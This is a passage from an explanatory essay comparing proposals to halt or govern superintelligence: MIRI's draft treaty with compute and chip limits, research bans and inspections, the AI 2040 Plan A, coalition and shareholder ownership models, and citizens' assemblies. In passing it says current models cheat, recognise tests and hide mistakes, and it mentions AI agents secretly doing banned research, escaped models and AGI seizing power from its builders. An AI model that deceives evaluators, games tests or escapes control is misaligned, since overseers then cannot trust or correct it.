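The ceiling of 10²⁴ operations is only about three times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, and a hundredth of the threshold in California's law. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above it. The treaty would let people keep using those models, partly because nobody can recall published weights, but not retrain them extensively. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and they think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

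The limit of 16 chips works together with the limits on training. In a fast, low-precision mode, and allowing for time lost to moving data, an H100 can do about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so 16 of them can do 1.6 × 10¹⁶. A cluster just small enough to escape monitoring would take this long to reach the two main thresholds:

10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) = 625,000 seconds, or about a week

10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) = 62.5 million seconds, or about two years

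A hidden cluster of this size could therefore carry out a run that needed approval, but a forbidden run would be impractically slow. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement compares sixteen H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Someone might try to evade the rule by linking many small clusters, so chips that share a fast enough connection would count as one cluster.

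Governments would have 120 days to bring all larger clusters into declared sites. Companies could keep their chips and go on selling access to existing models. Training requires chips to exchange data much faster than running a finished model does, so inspectors could insist on connections that are too slow for training but fast enough to run finished models. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

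### Why the ban extends to research

If the draft limited only computing, AI could keep improving. The operations needed to reach a given level of ability have fallen about threefold a year, so after n years a run at the limit could do what once took this many operations:

10²⁴ × 3ⁿ

After a little over four years, a legal training run would match one that originally took 10²⁶ operations. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the necessary computing about sevenfold. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research into better ways of training general-purpose AI, training spread across unmonitored sites, and more efficient AI chips. Where they prohibit such work, nobody could fund, teach or publish it either. Research on particular uses, such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs, would remain legal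 as long as it did not make AI more capable in general.

To enforce the restrictions on research, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in organisations that might do forbidden work. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at about 5,000 people, few enough to monitor. They call restrictions on research controversial and "normally a bad idea". Their main precedent is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it. The courts never settled whether that rule violates freedom of speech.

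The plan to track researchers is less effective now that AI does some of the research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that the models of the time did not obviously seem able to contribute much to superintelligence. A year later, by Anthropic's estimate, Claude led about a quarter of the company's research and development. Under the draft, a company could keep such a model running in an approved data centre, where thousands of agents could secretly work on better training methods. To detect this, inspectors would have to look at what the models were working on, which is far more intrusive than checking whether the chips were being used for training. Scher and colleagues gave this as a reason to stop early, and it also means that their draft would need stronger controls now than when they wrote it.

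### Two governments, each with a veto

An executive council would govern the agreement. At first only the United States and China would belong to it, and both would have to consent to every decision. They could later admit other powerful countries. A coalition technical body would track chips, test models and propose new limits. In an emergency its director-general could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it. Scher and colleagues chose a small council because it could act quickly and because no agreement could work without these two countries.

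Any member could ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspicious site. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours, and each country would face at most 20 inspections of this kind a year. But the council would have to approve each one unanimously, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own data centres. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues based these inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it.

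Their plan depends less on these visits than the IAEA's safeguards do. Inspectors would already be at the declared sites, and each government would use its own satellites and spies. Members would offer asylum to people who reported violations. If one country refused an inspection, the other would become suspicious. The draft permits sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes against a project that breaks the ban.

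*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published with Yudkowsky and Soares's book, would create a fifteen-member council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each have a seat, other countries would elect the remaining ten, and a majority of the council could order an inspection. If every country joined, majority rule would catch more cheating. But the United States and China might prefer a council where nobody could outvote them, so they may join only if the inspection rule is weaker.

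Scher and colleagues concede that governments lack the political will for such an agreement, and they describe how it might develop in six stages. The United States and China would begin by promising not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other essential services, and they would start tracking chips. Next they would open secure channels between officials, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems and give notice of large training runs. They would then negotiate limits and test ways of checking compliance before putting the full agreement into force. The last two stages would be solving the problems of superintelligence and building it safely.

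The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to open in September 2026 resembles part of the plan's second stage. The limits come in the fourth stage, and the plan has no dates. On the simple extrapolation from Cotra's figures, superintelligence could arrive within a year, so governments would have to move through these stages much faster than they have usually negotiated arms control.

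### The costs its authors concede

The agreement would deprive people of useful abilities that stronger models would have had. It would also end the American lead in AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. Scher and colleagues accept all of this because they think racing towards superintelligence is more dangerous. They do not estimate the size of the losses, which would grow every year the ban lasted.

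Scher and colleagues also concede that a government could abuse the power to monitor computing and track researchers. They reply that without a ban, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling an aligned superintelligence, with little public oversight. That is a reason to fear the present course, but the new powers would still be dangerous in a country with weak courts. They suggest narrow legal limits and international oversight, but these would help most in countries where abuse is already least likely.

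Letting owners keep their chips preserves the benefits of current AI, but a government that broke the agreement could start training almost at once. If countries destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, a government that cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild.

### Shorter demands

Most campaigners for a ban ask for something simpler. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute released a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports building it (*Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*). In Asia Times, one signatory contrasted the statement with the institute's 2023 letter, which asked only for a temporary pause.

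Over 50,000 people signed the statement, including five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump (Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025)). The statement could attract such different people because it leaves out the details they might dispute, such as how much computing power to allow or who would carry out inspections.

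ControlAI, a campaign group, works mainly by persuading legislators. *The Direct Institutional Plan* sets out its approach in two steps: design policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it, then inform everyone involved in the democratic process. The group defines superintelligence as AI more intelligent than all of humanity combined. A ban on that alone would take effect very late, so the plan would depend mostly on the rules for earlier technologies. ControlAI does not oppose AI in general, and in its *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* it told the US government that the country could safely build many kinds. In Canada, politicians from several parties have backed its call for an international "trust but verify" ban, according to the AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*.

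*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) offers the most detailed alternative to MIRI's draft. Aguirre describes AGI as a combination of high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, and thinks the danger lies in having all three. Developers could still build powerful "Tool AI" that lacks at least one of them, such as a program that only predicts the shapes of proteins. Aguirre would limit computing, require companies to report it, tighten regulation as risk increases, and make developers of the most dangerous systems pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The distinction between tools and AGI is harder to maintain now that companies sell general-purpose agents that work for hours without supervision.

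The essay's *Appendixes* propose limits of 10²⁷ operations for training a system and 10²⁰ operations a second for running one, which is roughly the output of 100,000 H100s at full speed. The training limit is a thousand times MIRI's, so it would permit many models that MIRI's would forbid. Aguirre would also count the computing used to train a larger model toward the total for any smaller model trained on its outputs, which stops developers from splitting a forbidden run in two. An international agency could lower the limits as algorithms improved. It would need to do so often. If algorithms have kept improving threefold a year, the same amount of training computing is now almost seven times as effective as it was when Aguirre published the essay in March 2025.

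Some legislators want to start with national law. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on bills in the United States and Britain. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled another bill, which would ban superintelligence permanently and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Scher and colleagues estimate that an American ban alone might gain only about six months, but the United States could hardly ask China to stop while American companies continued.

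### Would a halt help authoritarian states?

Amodei objects that a halt is infeasible and could let an authoritarian state build the most powerful AI first. This is a strong argument against the United States stopping alone. If American companies stopped and Chinese companies did not, the Chinese government could take the lead within a year and might use that lead to dominate other countries.

Advocates of a treaty answer that China would have to stop too. In Aguirre's plan, the United States would pause first and press other countries to follow, but it could resume if they refused. Aguirre also questions the value of winning, because he expects AGI to take power from whoever builds it. If that is right, the Chinese government has as much reason as the American one to want a ban. But the argument only works if Chinese leaders believe it, because a government that expects to control its superintelligence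 will see a ban as an opportunity to get ahead by cheating.

Cheating would probably be easier for an authoritarian state. A Chinese engineer who exposed a secret project would take a much greater personal risk than an American one, and China's press could not investigate it freely. MIRI's draft offers asylum to whistleblowers, but they would first have to escape. So even if the treaty treated both countries equally, the United States would have more reason than China to fear a hidden project.

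Amodei's plan has a similar problem. If China is only about six months behind, the United States cannot take the extra year or two he wants for safety research without losing its lead, unless it persuades China to slow down too. His plan would require less of China than a treaty would, since both countries could keep building, but it would still eventually depend on Chinese restraint and some way to verify it.

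### Who would decide that it is safe

The proposals differ in what it would take to lift the ban.

| Proposal | What would have to happen first | Who could lift the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Years of success in alignment research, agreement that the methods work, controls on misuse and a globally monitored project | The executive council, unanimously |
| Aguirre | Strong evidence of safety, for example a mathematical guarantee | An international agency, in consultation with its member states |
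| October 2025 statement | Scientific consensus and public support | Nobody named |
| Sanders's bill | Nothing, because the ban is permanent | A later Congress, by repealing the law |

Scher and colleagues offer their conditions as suggestions, and governments might add others, such as a plan for dealing with mass unemployment. Because the council must agree unanimously to lift the ban, the United States or China could keep it in place after everyone else thought it safe to proceed. Either government could also demand something unrelated in return for its consent.

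A years-long record of success would be hard to build during a ban because nobody would have a superintelligence to test. Researchers could still study the most capable models that existed when the ban began, and those already cheat, recognise tests and hide mistakes well enough to be worth studying. Amodei's comparison with studying human psychology in bacteria would apply if researchers had only small models. They could not watch how the faults change as models become more capable unless the technical body allowed a special experiment, so some of the evidence would have to come from theory.

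At a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, scientists agreed on a list of the most important problems in AI safety, published as the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Agreeing that those problems are solved would be much harder. AI companies employ many of the people best qualified to judge, and those people would gain from a favourable answer. A usable rule would have to specify who votes, how large a majority counts as consensus and how much risk is acceptable. If 95% of experts called superintelligence safe because they put the chance of extinction at 1%, the expected deaths would still be 82 million.

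Public support is easier to measure, at least in democracies. In an American poll quoted in the discussion beneath plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), 64% of people thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, and 5% supported fast, unregulated development. People may change their minds if an AI company promises a cure for cancer or a rival country appears to be cheating. The statement does not specify whose support would count. American voters could reject superintelligence while China's government, which does not hold free national elections, declared that its people supported it.

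Whoever decides would also have to understand the evidence. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, propose that decision-makers demonstrate this understanding before approving a system. They would have to explain the argument for its safety, predict what would happen if conditions changed, challenge the argument and revise it when new evidence came in. They would also list what they did not understand and say whether it mattered. Barrett and colleagues worked through the method using the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They also designed tests of understanding for a simpler case, a robotics company that uses an AI coding agent, but have not yet given them to anyone. Such a test could at least show when the members of a council were relying on advice they could not assess. If only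 another advanced AI could assess that advice, the council could approve a new system only by trusting that AI.

Scher and colleagues suggest that once MIRI's ban is lifted, superintelligence should come from a single cautious project under worldwide monitoring rather than a renewed race. The governments that had agreed to stop would then have to agree on who would own and direct that project.

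## Joint projects, shared ownership and public decisions

A superintelligence that did exactly what its owners wanted would leave everyone else dependent on those owners. Several proposals therefore address who should own and control it. They would hand the technology to a coalition of governments, sell shares in it to investors around the world, spread it across dozens of companies, or let randomly chosen citizens help decide how fast it is developed.

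| | Coalition project | Open global investment | Plan A | Citizens' assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the system | Member states and other investors, with 52% for the United States | Shareholders worldwide | Dozens of companies in several countries | The same companies as now |
| Who can stop it | The founding states, by voting or with kill switches | The company or its host government | Regulators, or a rival power that forces the destruction of computing capacity | Companies and governments that accept the assembly's judgement |
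| Who receives the gains | Investors, with a tenth for all cooperating countries | Shareholders, and governments through taxes | Companies, and citizens through a dividend | The same people as now |
| What protects a minority | Four of the nine founders can block a major decision | Property law | Public research and many competing developers | A lottery that gives everyone an equal chance of a seat |

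### A project owned by a coalition of states

Governments have built expensive technology together before. CERN, the European physics laboratory that runs the Large Hadron Collider, gets most of its money from its member states, roughly in proportion to national income, and each has one vote in its council. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) doubts that a "CERN for AGI" could keep secrets with an international staff, or move as fast as a company. CERN itself has little need for secrecy, because stolen particle measurements can't do much harm.

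Intelsat, which built a global network of communications satellites, was more like a business. Its member states invested money, earned a return and voted in proportion to their use of the system. COMSAT, a private American company, managed it for the first 15 years, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*. The United States began with about 61% of the votes, but its share fell as other countries used the satellites more. Intelsat never had a complete monopoly. The Soviet Union and other socialist countries built a rival network, Intersputnik.

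*My favourite version of an international AGI project* (MacAskill, 2026) adapts the Intelsat model to AI. The full version, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), includes a draft treaty. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group in the hope that this would make China more willing to join later. Other countries, large companies and individuals could also invest.

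The project would hire one or more existing developers, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times as large as they could otherwise afford. Members would ban any other training run above 10²⁷ operations unless the project approved it. MacAskill accepts that the extra money would bring AGI sooner. In return, the project would have a lead long enough to slow down or pause for months at the most dangerous moments.

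The United States would own 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. All countries in good standing would share 10%, half divided equally and half by population. A country would be in good standing if it had not attacked members or trained frontier models without permission. Later investors could buy the remaining 23%. If every country qualified for the shared 10%, India, with nearly a fifth of the world's people, would receive about 0.9% of the profits. It would not have to invest anything, and members would promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. Countries that lost their good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

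Only countries would vote, in proportion to their equity. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what limits to put on its aims, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Any four founders could therefore block a major decision.

Forethought's draft treaty leaves out the second condition, which turns out to matter a great deal. Suppose that companies and individuals bought the whole 23% on offer. Their shares would carry no votes, so only 77% of the equity would count, and the American share of the vote would be:

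52 ÷ 77 = 67.5%

That is just over two-thirds, so the United States could make every major decision alone, including changing the treaty. It would have the same share of the votes at the start, before anyone had bought the 23%. The draft does not say whether shares without votes still count towards the total. If they do, the result would be different. Eight allies who had paid for 15% of the project would want to settle this before signing.

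The plan also has physical safeguards in case the American government tries to take over. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt the model's weights and give each founding country a piece, so that nobody could read them unless six of the nine agreed.

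Cryptographers already know how to split a key in this way. Suppose the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis. Two points determine a line, so any two people who each know a different point can find the secret, while one person alone learns nothing useful. For six out of nine, cryptographers use a curve that takes six points to determine. However, a computer normally has to decrypt a model's weights to run it. A government that seized a working data centre might be able to copy the decrypted weights from its machines, so the split key would help only if the chips also kept the weights secret.

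The most serious objection is that the United States might dominate the project, or seize it once AGI arrived. MacAskill replies that the realistic alternatives include an American project with no foreign checks. A coalition's members would each fear losing power to the others, so they would insist on safeguards, including a rule against training the AI to be loyal to any one country or person. The allies could also bargain by threatening to build a rival system, and the Netherlands could threaten to withhold the machines that make advanced chips. The *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that mid-sized economies could produce competitive frontier models if they pooled their computing power and talent, though they would probably need to invest much more to keep up.

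The allies' threats would work best before AGI existed, because afterwards the United States might need neither their money nor their engineers. The draft treaty postpones the permanent arrangements until as late as five years after AGI, or 2045 if that comes first, and by then the allies could have little left to bargain with. Intelsat's American manager, by contrast, lost influence gradually because the business needed customers in other countries. MacAskill calls the preference for an international project tentative and names concentration of power as one of the main worries.

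### Shares in a regulated company

The United States has already broken an agreement of this kind with Britain. During the Second World War it promised to keep cooperating fully with Britain on atomic energy after the war, but Congress cut off the exchange in 1946, and Britain had to develop its own bomb at great expense. Bostrom uses the case to argue that foreigners would be safer owning shares in an American company than relying on a promise from the American government. Congress can override a treaty by passing a later law, but the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property, and foreign shareholders can sue in American courts.

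Under Bostrom's proposal for open global investment, people and governments worldwide could buy shares in the companies that build AGI. A company would still have to obey its host government, which could forbid an unsafe model or stop development altogether. Bostrom considers two versions without choosing between them. In one, several companies compete, much as they do now. In the other, the government favours one company and holds back its rivals. A single country might own up to a fifth of the favoured company.

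Bostrom thinks wide ownership would make seizure less likely, because rich and powerful investors would resist it. China might also feel less pressure to race if it owned part of the leading American company, though Bostrom concedes this would not be enough to make America's rivals give up their own projects today.

Owning shares is different from controlling the company, because companies can issue shares with different numbers of votes. Bostrom illustrates this with three classes that carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes a share. Suppose a company has a billion shares. Fifty million people around the world own the ordinary ones, governments and pension funds own the middle class, and five founders own the rest:

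| Owners | Shares | Part of the profits | Votes | Part of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million people | 900 million, with 1 vote each | 90% | 900 million | 23.2% |
| Governments and pension funds | 98 million, with 10 votes each | 9.8% | 980 million | 25.3% |
| Five founders | 2 million, with 1,000 votes each | 0.2% | 2,000 million | 51.5% |

The founders would receive 0.2% of the profits but could outvote everyone else combined. A government that bought 200 million ordinary shares, 20% of the company, would have only about 5% of the votes. Bostrom calls the vote numbers illustrative and wants both profits and votes spread widely. But founders usually prefer to keep control. Bostrom notes that a few people already hold controlling stakes in Alphabet and Meta, even though anyone can buy shares in them.

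Bostrom argues that even unequal share ownership would be fairer to the world than an American government project, and uses the Gini coefficient to show it. This measure of inequality is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 if one person owns everything. If a fraction p of the world's people own equal parts of something and everybody else owns none of it, the coefficient is:

G = 1 − p

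Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population, so a project that belonged equally to all of them would score about 0.96. Bostrom's rough estimate for worldwide share ownership is 0.90 to 0.92. Taxes would spread the gains further, though most of the revenue would go to the company's home country. The comparison is more convincing for money than for influence. In the invented company above, five people have most of the votes. The poorest half of the world would have almost none, a problem Bostrom acknowledges, and he suggests that governments and charities could buy shares on poor people's behalf.

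The company could further protect foreign investors by putting data centres in several countries and requiring regular electronic messages to keep them running. Suppose nine countries each have a key for signing these messages, and the data centres shut down unless they receive messages from at least four of them. Any six countries could stop the data centres by withholding their messages, but five could not. This design is harder to defeat than an ordinary kill switch, because a government that cut a data centre's connections would also block the messages that keep it running.

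Readers objected that the paper's proposal would give an enormous fortune to the founders and early investors of AI companies, some of whom had made the world less safe by joining the race. Bostrom replied that society should not confiscate the wealth of people who had followed the existing rules, but that governments could tax the largest gains more heavily, for example with an extra 10% on gains above a trillion dollars.

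Other readers worried that the people who run a company could secretly train a superintelligence to favour them over the other shareholders. Bostrom answered that officials in a government project could do the same, while under open investment both the company and its host government would have to agree before anything went ahead. This is a good reason to prefer a regulated company to a government project with no outside check. It works less well if the executives and the government collude, or if the company becomes too powerful for the government to enforce its decisions. The proposed tax would also fail in the second case.

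Property law also gives the weakest protection to the investors Bostrom most wants to reassure. The American government has frozen or seized foreign owners' assets in past security crises, and Chinese shareholders would be obvious targets in a conflict over Taiwan. The government could also stop the company from selling its best AI abroad, which would leave Chinese investors owning part of a system their country could not use.

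### Dozens of companies and open research

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends "Plan A", which is meant to prevent anyone from getting far enough ahead to dominate the rest. Its six authors include Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. They present the plan as a story because they think writing out how a policy would succeed exposes its weaknesses.

In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race and delay superintelligence until 2040. They declare their computing sites and temporarily stop training new models. After long negotiations, training resumes under total research transparency, which requires companies to publish their algorithms and let outsiders study their models. Dozens of companies in different countries then catch up with the leaders. Kokotajlo told Axios, in *First look* (2026), that companies should be open about "everything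 but the model weights".

If AI research is public, nobody gains much by racing to make a discovery in secret, and outside researchers can check whether a company is training its AI to serve its executives. MIRI's draft treaty, however, would make it illegal to publish much of this research. Plan A would publish algorithms but keep model weights private, because anyone who had the weights could remove a model's safeguards or use it to start a secret project. Plan A projects that AI will go from outperforming the top human experts to superintelligence in only two months unless somebody slows it down. Published algorithms would help a secret project too, so the plan depends on finding and controlling large stocks of chips.

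The authors prefer Plan A to a complete halt because they expect a halt to collapse within a decade or so and start another race. By their test, quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, a halt is better if the agreement is stable and more capable models would not help much with safety research, while Plan A is better if the agreement is fragile and such models would be both safe and useful. They say they are uncertain, and even the kind of halt they prefer would end after several years of planning.

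To discourage cheating, each country would build its new data centres where its rival could easily reach them. China's would be in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the agreement broke down, American and Canadian forces would move to capture the Chinese data centres, and China would destroy its chips to keep them out of American hands. In Mongolia, the roles would be reversed. A country that broke the agreement would therefore lose most of the computing power it needed to profit from doing so. The proposal calls this "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine under which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return.

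Plan A would still transform the economy. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo, describes an economy that roughly doubles each year. By the mid-2030s, only 8% of Americans would have paid jobs. Buteau explains in *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast* that governments would auction a limited number of permits for AI and robots and pay the proceeds to citizens as a dividend. Foreigners would receive less than Americans. According to a reader's comment on *Job-less utopia*, the authors thought this more plausible than an equal payment. Most people would then live on money from a government that no longer needed their labour. They could see how companies trained their AI but would have little power to make a government keep paying them.

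The most damaging criticism concerns how the countries would settle disagreements. In one episode, a Chinese company discovers a way for AI to keep learning after its release. American regulators think it is too dangerous and Chinese regulators do not. The two presidents shout, threaten and bargain until both agree to ban it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that governments normally sign agreements to avoid settling disputes by threats, while this one would give each country power over much of its rival's economy without rules for resolving a dispute. The critic doubts that such rules would be easy to add, because the United States and China would each reject a procedure that let the other win.

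One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to propose and would welcome a better proposal. The author argued that even without voting rules, open research and a shared ability to destroy chips would improve on the present race. That is plausible once both governments have joined, since each would at least know what the other was doing, but it does not give them enough reason to join. Giving both a veto, as MIRI's draft does, would be one answer, but Plan A keeps development going, so the two governments would constantly have to decide on new training methods.

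The data centres could also make a crisis worse. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that nuclear deterrence depends on weapons that can survive a first strike, whereas these data centres would be easy targets. A government that feared losing its chips might attack first after a false alarm. Friedman also criticises the plan for treating Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than countries with their own interests. Canada, for example, might not want to host a Chinese facility that its closest ally had promised to storm.

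The plan also raises concerns about surveillance, because inspectors would need physical access to the computers that almost everybody relied on. According to the critic, the plan would guarantee consumers that their conversations were not stored, but only on the equivalent of at most 100,000 H100 chips. Up to 100 billion would have no such guarantee, a ratio of one protected chip to a million unprotected ones. The author who replied said that the plan could work with far more private use, and that surveillance would probably be worse if a few secretive companies or governments controlled AI. Even with more private use, citizens would still have to trust governments not to keep the data.

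The story also assumes that the American government acts wisely throughout, while China behaves as it would in real life. The authors expect strong opposition from the leading AI companies, which would lose their advantage. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was worth recommending what would be good, even to an audience that probably wouldn't listen.

### Citizens chosen at random

The public has little role in any of these plans until others have designed the institution. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) objects that a few executives and officials are already making decisions about AI that most Americans would reject. In a poll Austin cites, 57% wanted immediate federal regulation and 63% wanted a pause in AI development and data centre construction to allow time for safeguards.

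In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Audrey Tang propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. Landemore is a political scientist at Yale, and Tang is Taiwan's cyber ambassador. They begin with the puzzle that the AI race continued even after the heads of several leading companies agreed in September 2026 that AI should develop more slowly.

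They compare the situation to a stag hunt, a problem from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Any of them could leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, and the others would then get nothing. All the hunters would rather share the stag, but a hunter who expects the others to leave will leave too.

Invented numbers show how trust affects the choice. Suppose a country gains 10 if it and its rival both slow down, nothing if it slows down alone, and 6 if it races, whatever its rival does. If it thinks its rival will slow down with probability p, it should do the same when:

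10p > 6

It therefore needs to be more than 60% confident that its rival will slow down. A trustworthy report that the rival is doing so could be enough to end the race, even if nobody can punish cheating. But if racing while the rival holds back were worth 12, because the winner could dominate the world, racing would be better at every level of trust and no report would change that. Landemore and Tang assume that a lead which might ruin everybody, including the leader, is worth less than a shared slowdown. Governments that expect to control their superintelligence may disagree.

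Landemore and Tang think outside evaluators can supply part of the assurance, but not all. A rival government has little reason to trust evaluators who were let in by an American company and judge it by the company's own thresholds. Citizens from many countries would have less to gain from hiding a company's failures. But they would still need the evaluators' technical findings, so the evaluators' independence would matter just as much.

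In most citizens' assemblies, organisers choose members by lottery, often with adjustments for age, sex and region. The members hear from experts, discuss the evidence in small groups and vote on recommendations. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) argued for using these assemblies for AI. *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) described a worldwide assembly that organisers were setting up, though its first subject was climate change.

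A lottery makes it hard for the rich and powerful to buy seats, but a small assembly can miss small groups altogether. In a purely random assembly of 150 people, the chance of having no members from a group that makes up 1% of humanity is:

0.99¹⁵⁰ ≈ 22%

With 1,000 members the chance would be about 1 in 23,000. A minority with seats could still be outvoted, so an assembly might need a rule that no majority could override certain rights. A representative group of 150 would include only about 6 Americans and 26 Chinese people. That seems fair to the rest of the world, but it would be hard to persuade the US government to accept it.

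AI could bring more people into the consultation. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that assemblies have usually been limited to tens or hundreds of people, and sees promise in tools that summarise the views of many more. Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It’s Too Late* quotes Landemore's proposal that chatbots, which now reach more than a billion people, ask their users what they want from AI. AI companies would be running a consultation about limits on themselves, so someone else would have to control the questions and check the summaries.

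A citizens' assembly that takes months to deliberate is too slow to handle an emergency such as an escaped model. *What an AI citizens’ assembly should and should not decide* suggests that citizens could agree in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and review afterwards whether they stayed within those limits. This approach suits decisions such as when to shut down a data centre better than decisions about new research methods, because citizens cannot set detailed limits on methods nobody has invented.

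The harder problem is that an assembly cannot switch off a data centre or cut off a company's chips. Landemore and Tang reply that the way out of a stag hunt is to assure each side that the others will cooperate, and that this doesn't require putting all frontier AI under a single world power. Experience suggests that an assembly can have influence if a government commits to acting on the result. Ireland's government followed an assembly's advice to hold a referendum on abortion, and voters ended the constitutional ban in 2018. In France, President Macron promised to pass on a climate assembly's proposals "without filter" but later dropped or weakened many of them. An assembly on AI would need a firmer promise from at least Washington and Beijing.

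## Whether these plans entrench the leading developer

Some of the most detailed plans for slowing AI come from the companies that lead in it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all proposed rules for every frontier developer to follow. Critics suspect that such rules would entrench the companies proposing them by making their position harder to challenge. Some also see regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Entrenchment can happen without capture, because a legislature that no company had lobbied could still write a safety rule that only a rich company could afford to follow.

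### The critics' case

Karpf believes that Amodei's fears are genuine but calls his plan "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic". The government would make every competitor adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, so Anthropic would have to change little. Karpf expects Anthropic to revise any proposal that hinders it. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Karpf prefers a remedy suggested by Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the agency could already be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for harm.

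Amodei also asked the government to waive antitrust law for some safety talks between developers. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposes a way to structure safety talks until Washington has better leadership.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, object to restricting who may build or use advanced AI. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), they argue that licences would leave thousands of products dependent on a few companies' models, so one security flaw could affect them all. Those companies would also influence which opinions chatbots treat as acceptable, and could dismiss their critics as outsiders who did not understand the technology. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) warned that groups able to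 train or steal the strongest models could become "more powerful than any state".

Among these critics, Karpf wants the government to regulate AI companies more strictly, while Narayanan and Kapoor want it to avoid drastic restrictions and strengthen society's defences. A strict licensing law enforced by a tough public agency might satisfy Karpf, but Narayanan and Kapoor would still expect it to concentrate power.

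### The cost of compliance

Some compliance costs hardly depend on a company's size. Suppose that audits, tests and reports cost every frontier developer $20 million a year. Under the same rule, a company with annual revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.04% of it on compliance, while a challenger with revenue of $100 million would spend 20%, a share 500 times as large.

Comparing the cost with revenue overstates the burden on a well-funded start-up, which gets most of its money from investors. If the challenger had raised $2 billion to build a frontier model, the $20 million would be 1% of its budget. A company that can pay for the chips to train such a model can usually pay for the audit too. *Beyond Monoliths* (2025) finds that the computing power needed for training already excludes most organisations from the frontier, and that scarce data and competition for talent are further barriers.

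Lawmakers can also exempt small companies. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose applying frontier rules to large developers instead of to particular models or uses. California's law similarly places its heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million, for whom $20 million would be less than 4% of revenue. In its blueprint, OpenAI likewise promises to reduce risk "without locking today's industry structure into law". The Institute for Security and Technology replies that audits and pre-release tests would still be a "tollbooth" for any start-up trying to join the frontier. The cost to a start-up would depend on the threshold and on who paid for the audits and tests, and OpenAI's blueprint leaves both largely open.

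Regulators could charge companies in proportion to their revenue. If the two companies in the example shared their total cost of $40 million this way, each would pay about 0.08% of its revenue, which is only $80,000 for the challenger. This would not help with delays, because a month of testing could still hold back a start-up's only product, while a large company would have others to sell.

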